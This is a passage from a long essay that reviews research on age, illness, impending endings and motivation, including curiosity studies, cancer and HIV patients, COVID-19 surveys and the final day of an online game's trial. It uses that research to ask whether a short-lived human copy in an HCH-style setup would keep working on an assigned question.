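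To measure state curiosity, researchers showed each person 63 trivia questions, such as what to add to white sugar to make brown sugar (molasses). For each question, people had 20 seconds to guess, then rated how curious they were from 1 to 10 before seeing the answer.

As the researchers had predicted, trait curiosity was lower in older people (a correlation of −0.18 with age), while curiosity about the trivia questions was higher (0.16). Both differences are small, with age accounting for about 3% of the variation in each. The researchers estimated that a 75-year-old would score about 0.3 points lower than a 25-year-old on the four-point trait scale and about one point higher on the ten-point curiosity rating.

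State curiosity, or curiosity about the questions, was highest in the oldest people, but lower in middle-aged people than in the young. The researchers suggest that stress in middle age may be responsible. They had not planned this analysis and ask others to repeat it. If the result is right, the time people have left can't be the main influence on this kind of curiosity, because middle-aged people have less time left than the young and more than the old.

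Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr (2026), in *Curiosity in younger and older adults*, found a much stronger relationship, with a correlation of 0.42 between age and curiosity about trivia. They compared 80 people averaging 20 years old with 80 averaging 71. Some of this correlation reflects education, since the older group had about three more years of schooling and better-educated people were more curious. If we adjust for education using their other correlations, the figure falls to about 0.34. Comparing only the two ends of adulthood also tends to produce larger correlations than sampling every age, which is what Whatley and colleagues did.

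Hirsch and colleagues also divided trait curiosity into two types. Interest-type curiosity is the pleasure of learning something new. Deprivation-type curiosity is the discomfort of not knowing, which keeps people working at a problem until they solve it. Older people scored slightly higher than younger people on interest (16.1 against 15.2) and clearly lower on deprivation (10.0 against 12.7). The sum of the two scores is 1.8 points lower for older people.

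Whatley and colleagues combined items of both types into one trait curiosity score, so the decline they found might come entirely from the deprivation items. Questionnaires may also leave out much of what people mean by curiosity. In *Age differences in the conceptualization and experience of curiosity*, younger and older adults described curiosity in their own words, and about half of each group's responses didn't fit the established definitions the researchers compared them with.

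If the decline comes from deprivation, older people are losing the part of curiosity that a copy would need. One of the deprivation items measures how often people work hard on problems that have no immediate relevance, which describes most of the copy's job. The trivia results are also less reassuring than they look, because people who are curious about a trivia question learn the answer within seconds, without having to work it out. An older person's greater curiosity might make them happier to be told an interest rate without making them more willing to spend fifteen minutes estimating one.

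The trivia task is also a poor test of SST because participants get the answer quickly. The theory predicts less interest in knowledge whose benefit comes later, but the pleasure of learning about molasses is immediate. Whatley and colleagues mention that older people who take classes cite interest in learning as their reason more often than practical use. That also fits SST if we count the classes as enjoyable in themselves.

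Whatley and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve time horizons. Older people have had longer to accumulate knowledge, so a new question is more likely to connect with something they already know, and people tend to be most curious about things they half know. This is plausible, but the older people in their study guessed slightly fewer answers correctly than the younger ones and were less confident. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, older people did know more, guessing 12% of the answers correctly against 7% for younger people. A copy would have exactly the knowledge of the person he was copied from, so if accumulated knowledge causes the increase in curiosity with age, shortening his life wouldn't make him more curious.

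### Work that somebody else assigns

People in these studies were mostly free to follow their interests. A copy has an assignment, so he is more like an employee, or like a volunteer doing a tedious memory test in a laboratory.

The psychologist Thomas Hess proposed the selective engagement hypothesis to explain when older people put effort into such tasks. As Whatley and colleagues explain it, thinking hard becomes more taxing with age because people have fewer mental resources and tire more easily. Older people therefore become less willing to take on a difficult task unless it matters enough to them personally. An older volunteer might do badly on a list of random words because she sees no reason to try, but do much better when the material concerns her own life.

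This sounds like SST, and the two accounts often predict the same behavior for a 75-year-old, but they have different implications for a copy of a 35-year-old. On Hess's account, older people disengage because the effort is more taxing for them. It would be no more taxing for the copy than for the original, so the copy would have no new reason to disengage. On Carstensen's account, the short future itself gives him a reason. Evidence that older people avoid dull tasks therefore applies to the copy only to the extent that Hess's explanation is wrong or incomplete.

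Workplace studies can partly avoid this problem by asking how much of their career people have left. Someone aged 64 may be a year from retirement but twenty years from death. *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*, by Hélène Henry, Hannes Zacher and Donatienne Desmette, reviewed 33 studies, about half of which used a version of the Future Time Perspective scale about careers, with items such as "Most of my occupational life lies ahead of me".

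The studies often found that workers who saw a more open future were more engaged. In a sample of 234 women, general future time perspective correlated at 0.48 with emotional engagement at work, 0.31 with cognitive engagement and 0.22 with physical engagement. All the women were between 40 and 45, so old age can't explain these results. But the researchers measured everything at one time, and a woman who enjoys her job may see a brighter future because of it.

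Many of the studies also distinguish between how much working time people think they have left and how many opportunities they see in it. Opportunities often matter more. Among 560 workers aged 21 to 64, those who saw more opportunities valued learning at work more highly. The amount of time left made no difference to how much they valued it once the researchers took opportunities into account. In two other samples, workers with more time left did have stronger learning goals (a correlation of 0.34), but those researchers didn't measure opportunities, so the correlation may partly reflect them.

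The results for taxi workers gave more support to the idea that time left affects motivation. Workers who saw opportunities were more motivated by the work itself, while those with more time left were more motivated by outside rewards and more willing to keep working. A copy presumably expects no wages or promotion, so he would lack the motive that seems to depend on time, however long he had left.

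People with short futures may feel more obliged to do their jobs properly. Among 176 people aged 65 to 79 who worked after retirement, those with a more limited future felt somewhat stronger obligations to do good work, cooperate with colleagues and be flexible about their hours. This link was significant only in a statistical model that included other factors, so it is weak evidence. It is still relevant because a copy who found his subquestion boring would have to rely on a sense of duty.

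In another study, 67 Chinese clerical workers reported on their work for 14 days. Those who saw their future as open performed better from moment to moment. Valuing good relationships with coworkers also improved performance by making people more satisfied with their jobs, and it helped more when they saw their future as limited. SST would predict this, but it is a bad sign for someone who works alone and never meets the person who asked the question.

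The kind of work also matters. In a study of 168 employees, older workers generally saw fewer opportunities ahead, but the difference was smaller in complex jobs, which partly protected their performance. Another team found that people who saw few opportunities tended to be more engaged if they had more control over how they did their work, but found no such link among people who saw many. Neither result concerns workers whose jobs are about to end.

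SST also gives a reason to expect older workers to handle the emotional demands of a job differently, such as staying polite to a rude customer. *The influence of age on emotion-regulatory strategies, emotional work demands* (Popucza, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) is a review of 26 studies of how workers manage their emotions and how this affects their health and work. Older workers did better in several studies, but in others younger workers did better or there was no difference, and the reviewers found no general pattern.

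A workplace limits how selective people can be. A receptionist can't avoid patients the way a retired woman can avoid a tiresome acquaintance. A human copy with one workspace and one question to answer has even fewer options, although he can still let his mind wander or give a careless answer.

### Whether perceived time explains the age differences

Researchers can't assign people to be old, so any of these comparisons might reflect something that accompanies age rather than age itself. For example, Whatley and colleagues mention a study in which older people who were more curious at the start were more likely to be alive five years later. If incurious people die sooner, the 80-year-olds who remain will be more curious than their generation used to be, and comparing them with 30-year-olds will hide some of the decline in curiosity. Volunteers for a half-hour online quiz are probably more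 curious still. Generation might matter too, since today's 80-year-olds spent most of their lives unable to look up an answer within seconds and may enjoy trivia more as a result.

To test whether time left explains an age difference, researchers usually measure future time perspective and check whether the difference shrinks among people with similar scores. Sometimes it does. In *Age differences in the understanding of wealth and power*, 133 people aged 18 to 78 described what people could do with wealth and power and what they themselves would like to do with them. Older people gave more answers about helping others, and future time perspective fully accounted for the difference. Chu, Tsai and Fung's finding about trait curiosity is similar.

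But a statistical adjustment like this can't show that a shorter future caused the difference. Health, for instance, tends to decline with age, and people in poor health see less time ahead of them. If poor health also made people less curious, adjusting for future time perspective would reduce the age difference even if people's sense of how long they had left had no effect on their curiosity.

Adjusting for perceived time can also produce the opposite of what SST predicts. *Hour Glass Half Full or Half Empty* measured how much 3,933 Americans aged 18 to 93 dwelt on negative events. According to SST, older people should dwell on them less because their time is short. Older people did dwell on them less, but people who focused on their limited time dwelt on them more. When the researchers adjusted for perceived time, the advantage of older people grew. Older people seemed to be better at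 letting go of bad events despite feeling short of time.

The same study found that answers to the Future Time Perspective scale fit two dimensions, future opportunities and limited time, better than one. Until about age 60, people focused more on their opportunities than on their limited time. After that, the balance shifted toward limited time, even when the researchers controlled for health and retirement. A person can score high on both dimensions, like a 70-year-old with a full calendar who knows she won't have many more such years. Averaging all ten items gives her the same middling score as someone with no strong feelings about the future.

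Some of the split may come from the wording, since the items about a limited future are also the reverse-scored ones. Even so, items like "My future is filled with possibilities" clearly reflect more than the number of years left. Li's *In control of future time*, a study of 372 people, found that age was less strongly linked to seeing the future as limited among those who felt in control of their lives. In the workplace review, more optimistic people tended to see more opportunities ahead (a correlation of 0.40), and healthier people tended to see a somewhat more open future.

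This probably matters in Bae and colleagues' own survey of 271 older Koreans. People who felt six to ten years younger than their age saw more time ahead of them than people who felt more than ten years older (about 3.2 against 2.5 on the seven-point scale). SST seems to predict that the younger-feeling group would care less about emotional goals. But their ratings were about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale, both for emotional goals such as understanding their own feelings and for independence, acceptance by others and productivity. People who feel young seem to care more about every kind of goal, perhaps because they are healthier. SST is about the priority of one goal over another, and that hardly differed between the two groups.

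In their introduction to a 2022 symposium, Chu and Carstensen acknowledged that several studies had found no link between a more limited future time perspective and either better emotional well-being or a stronger positivity effect, and that in some studies people with a limited perspective felt worse. These findings are a serious problem for the theory's explanation of why older people tend to feel better. One talk at the symposium examined the structure of the scale, and another introduced a new measure, "time savoring".

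Blaming the scale is reasonable. If it partly measures health and optimism, sick or pessimistic people will appear to have short horizons and will also report feeling worse, whatever effect a short horizon has by itself. But the same fault would affect the studies in which the scale did explain an age difference, including the ones on curiosity and on wealth and power, so researchers can't keep those results and discard the others. A better test would compare people of the same age who have very different amounts of time left.

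## People who are seriously ill or dying

A 37-year-old with a fatal illness may have less time left than a healthy 75-year-old, so researchers who study seriously ill people can separate the effects of time left from those of age. But serious illness usually also brings pain, tiredness, low mood and dependence on others, which a short-lived copy of a healthy man would not have.

### Men with HIV

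Carstensen and Fredrickson published the best-known comparison of this kind in 1998. They studied three groups of men whose average age was 37: men without HIV, men with HIV but no symptoms, and men with HIV and symptoms (described in *Living With Limited Time*, Sullivan-Singh, Stanton and Low, 2015). Until effective combination treatment arrived in 1996, men with symptoms could usually expect to die within a few years.

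The men did the card-sorting task from Fredrickson and Carstensen's earlier study, and the researchers inferred from their groupings what they were paying attention to. A man who puts his sister with an old friend, and a tiresome cousin with a rude neighbor, is sorting by how he expects to feel around them. If he puts the old friend with a new acquaintance because he expects to see a lot of both, he is sorting by future contact. If he puts a teacher with an author, he is probably thinking about what he could learn from them.

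Men with symptoms gave more weight to how they expected to feel than the other two groups did, just as older people had done compared with younger ones. *Socio-Emotional Selectivity in Patients With Severe Chronic or Life-Threatening Conditions* (Ingwald, Mussehl and Gaschler, 2026) describes the other two groups as more focused on the future and on knowledge. Because all three groups were about the same age, neither an aging brain nor decades of accumulated friendships can explain the difference.

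However, the men without symptoms also knew they had a virus that would probably kill them. If that knowledge were enough, their sorting should have shifted too. They may have expected many more good years, which would fit SST. Or feeling ill may cause the shift, which would then have little to do with time. The study can't separate these explanations, and it compared different men instead of following the same men as they became sicker. The men without symptoms are the better match for a copy, who would also feel well and know his time was short, although he would have minutes left instead of years.

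The sorting task also didn't measure whether the sick men had lost interest in ideas. Healthtalk's *HIV and thinking about the future*, a collection of patients' accounts, quotes one person with HIV who said that awareness of mortality "focuses your life to do things that you want to do". For someone who likes solving problems, that could mean working on them more.

### Women with breast cancer

Sullivan-Singh and colleagues asked 113 women with metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, and 50 women without cancer to list their everyday goals. The women with cancer were 57 years old on average, and the others were 53. Two raters checked each goal for six features. The table shows the average percentage of a woman's goals that had each feature. These percentages add up to more than 100 because one goal could have several features.

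| Feature of the goal | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the present | 78% | 61% |
| Emotional satisfaction | 76% | 62% |
| Time with close others | 32% | 24% |
| Planning for the future | 32% | 42% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 14% | 10% |
| Meeting new people or seeing distant contacts | 19% | 16% |

Only the differences in enjoyment, emotional satisfaction and planning were statistically significant, and they were fairly large, at about 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations. The women with cancer also favored emotion over knowledge more strongly than the others did, as SST predicts, but that difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation. It came entirely from the emotional goals, since knowledge goals did not make up a smaller share of the sick women's lists.

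The women with cancer also listed fewer goals, 6.5 on average against 8.9 for the healthy women. Multiplying these averages by the percentages gives a rough count of each kind. Both groups had about 0.9 knowledge goals. The women with cancer had about 5.0 goals involving emotional satisfaction, against 5.5 for the healthy women, and about 2.1 involving planning, against 3.7. So the women with cancer had fewer plans, but they don't seem to have taken on more emotional goals.

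This is encouraging for the copy, but the raters classed "learn more about my disease and drugs" as a future-oriented goal. A patient can use that knowledge at her next appointment, and she has a personal reason to want it. The study doesn't report how many of the knowledge goals were about cancer.

The raters knew which women had cancer, and one rater, Sullivan-Singh, expected a difference. Deciding whether a goal involves enjoying the present takes some judgment, so bias may have inflated the largest differences in the table. The researchers also assumed that the women with cancer saw less time ahead, but they reported no measure of this.

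The researchers checked whether goals varied with the time since diagnosis. They estimated that emotional satisfaction featured in 70% of a woman's goals three months after she learned that her cancer had spread, and in 79% after about five years. The share for knowledge stayed at 13% or 14%. If individual women change in this way, the shift takes years, and a short-lived copy would be gone before the shift had properly started. But the researchers asked each woman about her goals only once, and women who survive for five years may differ from the rest in other ways.

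SST also predicts a positivity effect in these women, but Sullivan-Singh and colleagues didn't find one. In a test of attention to faces, neither group favored happy faces over neutral ones. The women with cancer took the test after an interview about their illness that had upset many of them, and the data were too weak to rule out an effect.

### Other patients

Martin Pinquart and Rainer Silbereisen compared newly diagnosed cancer patients with healthy people. According to Ingwald and colleagues, the patients more often prioritized familiar, emotionally close partners over new acquaintances, and the difference was clearest among young and middle-aged patients. SST predicts this, because a cancer diagnosis shortens a young person's expected future more than an old person's.

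The researchers also followed the patients for six months, and those who thought their treatment was succeeding became more interested in meeting new people. This is better evidence than a comparison between groups, because the same people changed as their prospects improved. But successful treatment probably also made them feel stronger and more cheerful, and either could make a person more sociable.

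*Life goals and purpose in life in cancer patients* (Pinquart, Silbereisen and Fröhlich, 2009) followed 153 patients from before chemotherapy until about nine months later. Patients who gave more importance to social goals at the start had a growing sense of purpose, while those who gave more importance to material goals had a declining one. The study had no healthy comparison group, so it can't show that cancer changed anyone's goals, but it suggests that patients do better with goals that suit their new circumstances. Similarly, a copy with fifteen minutes to live might feel little purpose if he still cared mainly about his savings.

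Ingwald and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of people with cancer, Alzheimer's disease and related conditions. They concluded that the findings consistently support SST, which overstates the evidence. Six of the studies examined whether social support goes with better well-being, which could be true even if SST is false. The reviewers had also hoped to test whether perceived time explains the link between severe illness and a preference for close relationships, but they found only indirect evidence.

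One study in the review did report that people with Alzheimer's disease had a sizable preference for emotionally meaningful activities (0.62 standard deviations). But Alzheimer's damages memory and the ability to imagine the future, and someone who will soon forget a new fact has little reason to learn it, however many years she has left.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

People who carry the gene for Huntington's disease can feel well for decades before the disease affects them. It gradually destroys control of movement and the ability to think, usually starting between 30 and 50. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene.

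For *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 British adults aged 19 to 66. All knew they were at risk, but none had symptoms or had taken the genetic test. The study had no comparison group, so it can't measure the size of any effect and can only show how a short time horizon feels to some of the people who have one.

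One 24-year-old man had believed for seven years that he would be "gone" at thirty. Participants described listing things to do before symptoms started, such as buying a house, having children or learning to drive, and one woman called this a "motivating force to keep going". SST wouldn't predict these goals, because most of the benefit of a house or a driving license comes later. These people seem to have been trying to fit an ordinary life into fewer years. Hurrying took away some of the pleasure, because they moved on to the next goal without celebrating the last. Participants also gave up distant plans. One had dropped a dream of moving to the countryside because it might be too far from medical care.

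Some of them used puzzles or recited names to check that their minds still worked, and some hoped that keeping their brains active would delay the disease, though they knew of no evidence for this. One woman was more afraid of losing her ability to read, as her father had, than of the physical symptoms. Mental activity evidently mattered a great deal to these people, but partly because they wanted to protect their future selves, a reason that doesn't apply to a copy, which has no future self.

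The older participants didn't feel that their risk was falling, although someone who reaches 66 without symptoms is much less likely to have the gene than a 20-year-old with the same family history. Their sense of how much time they had left depended on what they believed, and a copy's would too.

### What people write near death

In *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive*, Goranson et al. (2017) compared the writing of people who were about to die with that of people who only imagined it. They collected the 597 blog posts written in the last 12 weeks of life by 25 patients who died of cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis. They then asked 45 healthy people to imagine having terminal cancer and write a blog post.

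A word-counting program classed 1.7% of the patients' words as negative, compared with 2.3% for the people imagining it. The share of positive words was about the same. In a second study, the researchers compared the last words of 396 prisoners executed in Texas with statements by 117 people who imagined facing execution the next day. Negative words made up 2.6% of the real statements and 7.0% of the imagined ones, while positive words made up 9.2% of the real statements and 6.4% of the imagined ones. Averaged across both studies and all scoring methods, the real texts were 0.31 standard deviations more positive and 0.48 less negative than the imagined ones.

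These comparisons mainly show that people are bad at imagining how they would feel close to death, which is a reason to be careful with experiments that rely on imagination and with our own guesses about how a copy would feel. The comparisons don't show that approaching death changes people's goals. To test that, we need to compare dying people with their earlier selves or with similar people who have longer to live.

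Goranson et al. made both comparisons. The patients used more positive words as death approached, and no more negative ones. The prisoners' last words contained fewer negative words than 188 poems by death-row prisoners (in which 5.1% of words were negative), but no more positive ones. Both results are roughly what SST would predict. But patients may post mainly on days when they feel well enough, and a last statement is a different kind of writing from a poem. The prisoners also mentioned religion and other people more than those who imagined being in their place, but people saying goodbye to their families will talk about them whether or not their goals have changed.

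### Intellectual work by the dying

The blogs also give some idea of how much dying people write. In their last 12 weeks, the 25 patients each published about two posts a week. Before that they had averaged about 1.4, judging from the total of 2,616 posts and the average length of the blogs. Their posts didn't get noticeably shorter. But the researchers included only blogs that patients were still writing when they died, so people who had lost interest months earlier would mostly be missing. The writing of dying people is also rarely abstract. Discover Society's *Digital Afterlives* (2017) describes typical blogs by terminally ill people as medical updates, personal experiences and reflections.

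Some dying people take an interest in drier subjects. In Seliger's *Turning two lives into one, or, things that worry me about Bess*, a writer dying of cancer describes an evening on the couch reading a book about parking policy while Bess, whom he loved, wept and held his leg. Graham (2018) interviewed Ronni Bennett, who kept writing her blog about aging after learning that her cancer was incurable. *A Blogger Takes Flight* describes the life of Doug Gosling, who wrote about a wide variety of topics after being diagnosed with incurable prostate cancer at 49, though his approaching death prompted many of his reflections.

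The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had prostate cancer, wrote the last of the notes published as *On Certainty* two days before he died in 1951. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan developed his theory of mock theta functions in the last months of his life, when he was very ill. Their work was extremely abstract, and most of its benefit would go to other people after they died. So people with little time left can do such work, and may still want to.

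But we can't learn from these cases how often it happens. Suppose 1,000 scholars learn that they are dying, and ten of them produce something memorable afterward. Biographers will write about those ten whether the other 990 kept working quietly or stopped immediately. To estimate the proportion, a researcher would need a list of scholars made at the time of diagnosis and a record of what each of them did next.

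Even if a high proportion of dying scholars kept working, a copy might not. Wittgenstein and Ramanujan had organized their lives around their subjects, chose their own problems, and could expect credit for the results. A copy is assigned a question and gets no credit, so he might be more like a terminally ill accountant whose employer asks for another spreadsheet.

### Other effects of illness

Illness can also change people's goals without changing their time horizon. *Giving up on unattainable goals* (2007) proposes that people can do well by withdrawing their effort and commitment from a goal they can't reach. A woman too weak to travel may drop her plans for a trip even if she expects to live for another 20 years. This could explain much of the decline in planning among the women with breast cancer, but it less easily explains why a larger share of the goals they kept involved enjoyment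 and emotional satisfaction. If sick people's goals change mainly because some become unattainable, a copy should keep working, because he can still finish his subquestion in the time he has.

Pain and fatigue could have a similar effect, since both make it harder to think about next year. If they caused the shift in the breast cancer study, the women in the worst health should have had the most present-focused goals. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues found that physical health, symptoms and the number of places the cancer had spread to were mostly unrelated to the women's goals. This counts against the explanation but isn't decisive, because the study included only women who could walk and whose doctors expected them to live at least six months, and many of those who declined to take part said they were too ill. In the HIV study, pain and fatigue could explain the whole result, because only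 the men with symptoms differed from the others.

Mental tiredness may even hide the effect of a short horizon. Segerstrom, Geiger and colleagues argue in *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* that people need self-control to adjust their social choices to the time they have left. In two experiments, the effect of limited time on people's choice of social partners depended on how mentally tired those people were. If exhausted patients can't make this adjustment, studies of the sick may underestimate the effect of a short horizon on a fresh, healthy copy.

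Depression is a less likely cause of the shift toward emotional goals. The women with cancer had more symptoms of depression than the comparison group (14.4 against 10.8 on a 60-point scale). But depressed people usually lose interest in things they used to enjoy, so depression should reduce emotional goals as well as curiosity. Depression could explain why the women with cancer listed fewer goals, and perhaps why they showed no positivity effect.

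Dependence on family is a more serious problem for studies of social partners. A patient who needs help with washing, meals and trips to the hospital has practical reasons to put her relatives first. *Maximizing wellness in successful aging and cancer coping* (2015), a study of more than 300 women, found that those with late-stage breast cancer prioritized communication with their families, as older women did. These patients have treatment and perhaps the care of their children to discuss, so we would expect this even if their wants hadn't changed. Dependence could also explain much of the preference for familiar partners in Pinquart and Silbereisen's study. It is a poor explanation of the results on breast cancer patients' goals, because time with close others was not significantly more common among the sick women's goals.

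Other people also change how they behave when someone is seriously ill. Cedars-Sinai's *Ways to Be a Better Friend to Someone Who Has Cancer* (2023) warns that many people distance themselves from seriously ill friends, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *When You Have Cancer* (2022) mentions fear of the diagnosis as one reason. If acquaintances stay away while relatives visit more, a patient's social circle will shrink even if she wanted to keep everyone in it. This could fully explain a change in whom patients see, but only part of a change in whom they say they would like to see. It could explain that part because a patient whose friends have let her down might well come to prefer her sister's company.

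Genetic testing for Huntington's disease offers a way to avoid most of these problems. Consider people who have a 50% risk and no symptoms. Chance decides which of them inherited the gene, so before the test, those who will get good news should be similar in age, health and family history to those who will get bad news. Afterward, one group can expect a normal lifespan and the other a much shorter one, but both may stay well for some years. Researchers could record everyone's goals before the result and again a year later. They would still have to separate the effect of a shorter future from the distress of bad news, and most people at risk choose not to take the test. But if the two groups remained equally interested in learning, it would be hard to attribute the changes researchers see in sick people to shorter time horizons.

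## Real events that made the future look short

Researchers can't make people ill to see how their goals change, but they can study public events that shorten the future, or seem to, for healthy people of all ages at once. If the date is known in advance, they can question people before and after the event. They have studied events ranging from a political handover two months away to a missile that people expected within minutes. Researchers got better measurements from the slower events, but the faster ones are closer to the fifteen minutes or so that a copy in HCH might have.

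### The Hong Kong handover

Britain returned Hong Kong to China on July 1, 1997, a date the two governments had agreed on in 1984. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, treated the handover as a kind of ending and measured younger and older residents' preferences for social partners. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar partners. Two months before, younger people did too, but a year after, only older people did again.

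The return to the original pattern is the most useful part of this result. If younger people had simply been growing more attached to their families during those years, they wouldn't have returned to it. Hong Kong was in recession by the summer of 1998, which gave people plenty to worry about, so general anxiety about the future doesn't seem enough to cause the shift.

Nobody expected to die at the handover, and most new acquaintances would still be there a week later, so by the value-of-information argument young people had little reason to lose interest in them. If they lost interest anyway, that supports SST's stronger claim that an approaching ending changes what people want. But many families emigrated in the years before 1997. A young woman who planned to move to Vancouver had less use for a new friend in Hong Kong, and one whose brother was about to move had fewer chances left to see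 him. Either woman might choose to see a brother over a new acquaintance even if what she wanted in general hadn't changed.

It is also unclear which endings should count. The American workers who imagined their contracts running out were also facing an ending, and they turned toward their careers and away from helping colleagues. In both cases life would go on afterward, yet people's priorities shifted in different directions. Perhaps a brother matters more than a colleague, but SST doesn't specify in advance how final an ending has to be.

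### September 11 and SARS

Two later events reminded people that they could die. Fung and Carstensen reported in 2006 that shortly after the September 11 attacks in the United States, and during the 2003 outbreak in Hong Kong of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, younger people chose similar social partners to those older people chose. Jiang and Carstensen, who describe this work, add that it did not show how robust the shift was or how long it would last.

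Few of these people had much less time left than before. SARS killed about 300 of Hong Kong's nearly seven million people, so a healthy 25-year-old there could still expect to live for more than 50 years. This is consistent with SST, which concerns how much time people believe they have, and an epidemic may make life feel shorter than it is. A simpler explanation is that frightened people want to be with their families, as a child does when he hears thunder, regardless of how long they expect to live.

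If fear draws people toward their families, a copy who accepted his ending calmly might work on his subquestion much as the original would. If limited time draws them, staying calm wouldn't help. The handover is better evidence for the role of time because it involved less fear of death, though some residents were surely afraid of the new government.

### Four surveys during COVID-19

Jiang and Carstensen registered their hypotheses about the COVID-19 pandemic before collecting any data. They expected younger Americans to choose like older ones at its peak, and the usual age difference to return once the danger had receded. They ran the same survey four times, in April and May 2020 and, after vaccines had arrived, in March and June 2021. Each survey used a new sample, and together they covered 1,848 adults aged 18 to 93.

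Participants read a short description of COVID-19, including that it could be fatal, and then made the usual choice of spending half an hour with a relative, a new acquaintance or an author. The table shows the percentage of each age group that chose the relative.

| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over | Oldest minus youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 (254 people) | 66% | 71% | 77% | 11 points |
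| May 2020 (577 people) | 65% | 67% | 72% | 7 points |
| March 2021 (527 people) | 58% | 71% | 73% | 15 points |
| June 2021 (490 people) | 51% | 63% | 71% | 20 points |

As the researchers had predicted, the age difference was statistically significant in both 2021 surveys but not in either 2020 survey. They got the same result when they treated age as a continuous variable and adjusted for race, gender, education, employment and living alone. Most of the change was among younger people, as older people's choices changed little.

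Jiang and Carstensen conclude that younger adults' preferences at the peak were "indistinguishable" from older adults', which is a little too strong. In all four surveys, including the two at the peak, each older group chose the relative more often than the next younger one. The researchers planned their samples to detect a difference of 25 points, so they could easily have missed one of 10. And an age difference that is significant in one year but not in another hasn't necessarily changed by a significant amount.

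Comparing younger people's choices across years is more informative. About 65% chose the relative in 2020, against about 54% in the two 2021 surveys combined. With samples of this size, the 11-point fall is probably not due to chance, but it is modest. Even at the height of the pandemic, about a third of younger adults preferred to talk to the acquaintance or the author.

The surveys have no baseline from before the pandemic, so nobody knows what these people would have chosen in 2019. Jiang and Carstensen say that younger adults usually spread their choices evenly over the three partners, which would put the relative at about 33%. By that standard, young Americans were still far from normal in June 2021. But they also say that the share of participants choosing the close partner in past studies mostly ranged from 50% to 75%, which would make 51% fairly ordinary.

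Differences in who took part may explain some of the fall. The April 2020 sample included students from one university, and the June 2021 sample came from a different recruitment website. The researchers also accepted people only if neither they nor their families had caught COVID-19. That rule excluded few Americans in April 2020 but many by June 2021, so the later samples may have been unusually careful or isolated.

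In June 2021 the researchers also asked participants whether they were fully vaccinated. Among the 348 who were, 49% of younger people and 73% of older people chose the relative. Among the other 142, the figures were 57% and 65%, not a significant difference. Jiang and Carstensen infer that vaccines brought the age difference back, presumably by letting young people think about their long-term futures again.

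The figures for the unvaccinated only partly support this. Younger people without full vaccination chose the relative 8 points more often than vaccinated ones did, as SST predicts. Older people without it chose the relative 8 points less often than their vaccinated peers, even though an unvaccinated 70-year-old had, if anything, more reason to feel short of time. The unvaccinated group was also small, with about 58 younger and 37 older people, and it included people who were refusing the vaccine, some of whom presumably didn't think the virus was dangerous.

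At the time of the March 2021 survey, only 23% of Americans had received a vaccine, and the doses were going to older people and others at high risk. Most of the younger participants were therefore still unprotected, yet they chose the relative less often than young people had a year earlier. Seeing an end to the danger may have been enough to cause this difference.

Jiang and Carstensen didn't measure how much time people thought they had left. They did consider whether younger people chose relatives out of fear for their parents' or grandparents' lives. When they asked participants in May 2020 to explain their choices, none mentioned a threat to older relatives, and most said that family made them feel calm and protected. Younger people who named a particular relative most often named a husband or wife, which is odd because the question described someone they had not seen recently.

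These answers count against the idea that people were worried about their elders. But frightened people may want to feel calm and protected whatever they believe about how much time they have left. Lockdowns are another possible cause, since many people in the spring of 2020 had gone weeks without visiting their families and may have missed them more than usual.

Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen (2022), in *Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated With Lower Emotional Well-Being*, used the Future Time Perspective scale early in the pandemic to measure how much time 1,101 American adults felt they had left. Of these, 156 lived in assisted living facilities. Older people saw less time ahead than younger people, and age and perceived time were about as strongly related as in earlier studies. So the pandemic evidently didn't make young and old people feel equally short of time, which would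 have been SST's obvious explanation for their similar choices.

This result could still fit the theory if everyone felt they had less time left and if, below some point, having even less makes little difference to people's choices. The result also isn't decisive because the scale partly measures health and optimism. But the evidence that young people's choices changed during the pandemic is considerably better than the evidence about why they changed.

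If a shorter horizon was the cause, people can change within weeks, because the April 2020 survey took place that soon after the first surge of cases. The figures from women with breast cancer hinted at a shift over years. Even a few weeks is thousands of times longer than a copy's fifteen minutes.

### The last day of an online game

The pandemic only made death seem more likely for most people, but players testing the Korean online fantasy game ArcheAge knew that their characters would disappear. In the game, large numbers of people share one world, where they fight, trade, farm, build houses and complete tasks called quests. Before releasing it, the developer, XLGames, held trial periods for a limited number of players, and at the end it deleted every character and everything the characters had earned.

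*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) uses the full logs of the fourth trial, which lasted about 11 weeks in the winter of 2011–12. The logs contain about 275 million records from 81,174 players. The title refers to a saying attributed to Martin Luther, that he would still plant his apple tree if he knew the world would go to pieces tomorrow.

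The researchers compared each player's last day with their earlier days. They counted an action as unusually frequent if it was more than two standard deviations above the player's average, and unusually rare if more than two below. Suppose a player completed 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10 quests on five earlier days. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so 8 quests on the last day would count as unusually few. The researchers excluded players who had logged in on fewer than five days, which left 22,945.

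Someone who is bored with a game may stop doing quests and then quit, even if the game has years left to run. To separate this from the effect of the shutdown, Kang and colleagues analyzed players who stayed until the end separately from those who left earlier. On their last day, 3,150 of the stayers and 6,242 of the early leavers did something unusual. The remaining 59% of players did nothing that counted as unusual.

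The stayers' most consistent decline was in gaining levels, which makes a character stronger. Changing a character's abilities, completing quests and accepting new ones were also among the five most consistent declines. The players founded fewer expeditions, which are lasting clubs, but created more parties, which are temporary groups. They sent and received more mail and exchanged more items. They also made more items, probably because an attempt can fail, and on the last day failure no longer had consequences.

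According to Kang and colleagues, players do quests and gain levels mainly for the later benefits, not for enjoyment, so they stop when there is no time left to benefit. The value-of-information argument applies the same reasoning to a person's knowledge instead of a character's strength. This reasoning also explains why people gained levels in a world that was going to disappear, because in the third week a player still had two months to use a stronger character.

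Players who left early also gained fewer levels and completed fewer quests on their last day. If that wasn't just boredom, having no further use for a character is enough to make a player give up on progress, even when the game world continues. A copy would be in this position, since he would end while the people who wanted his answer carried on.

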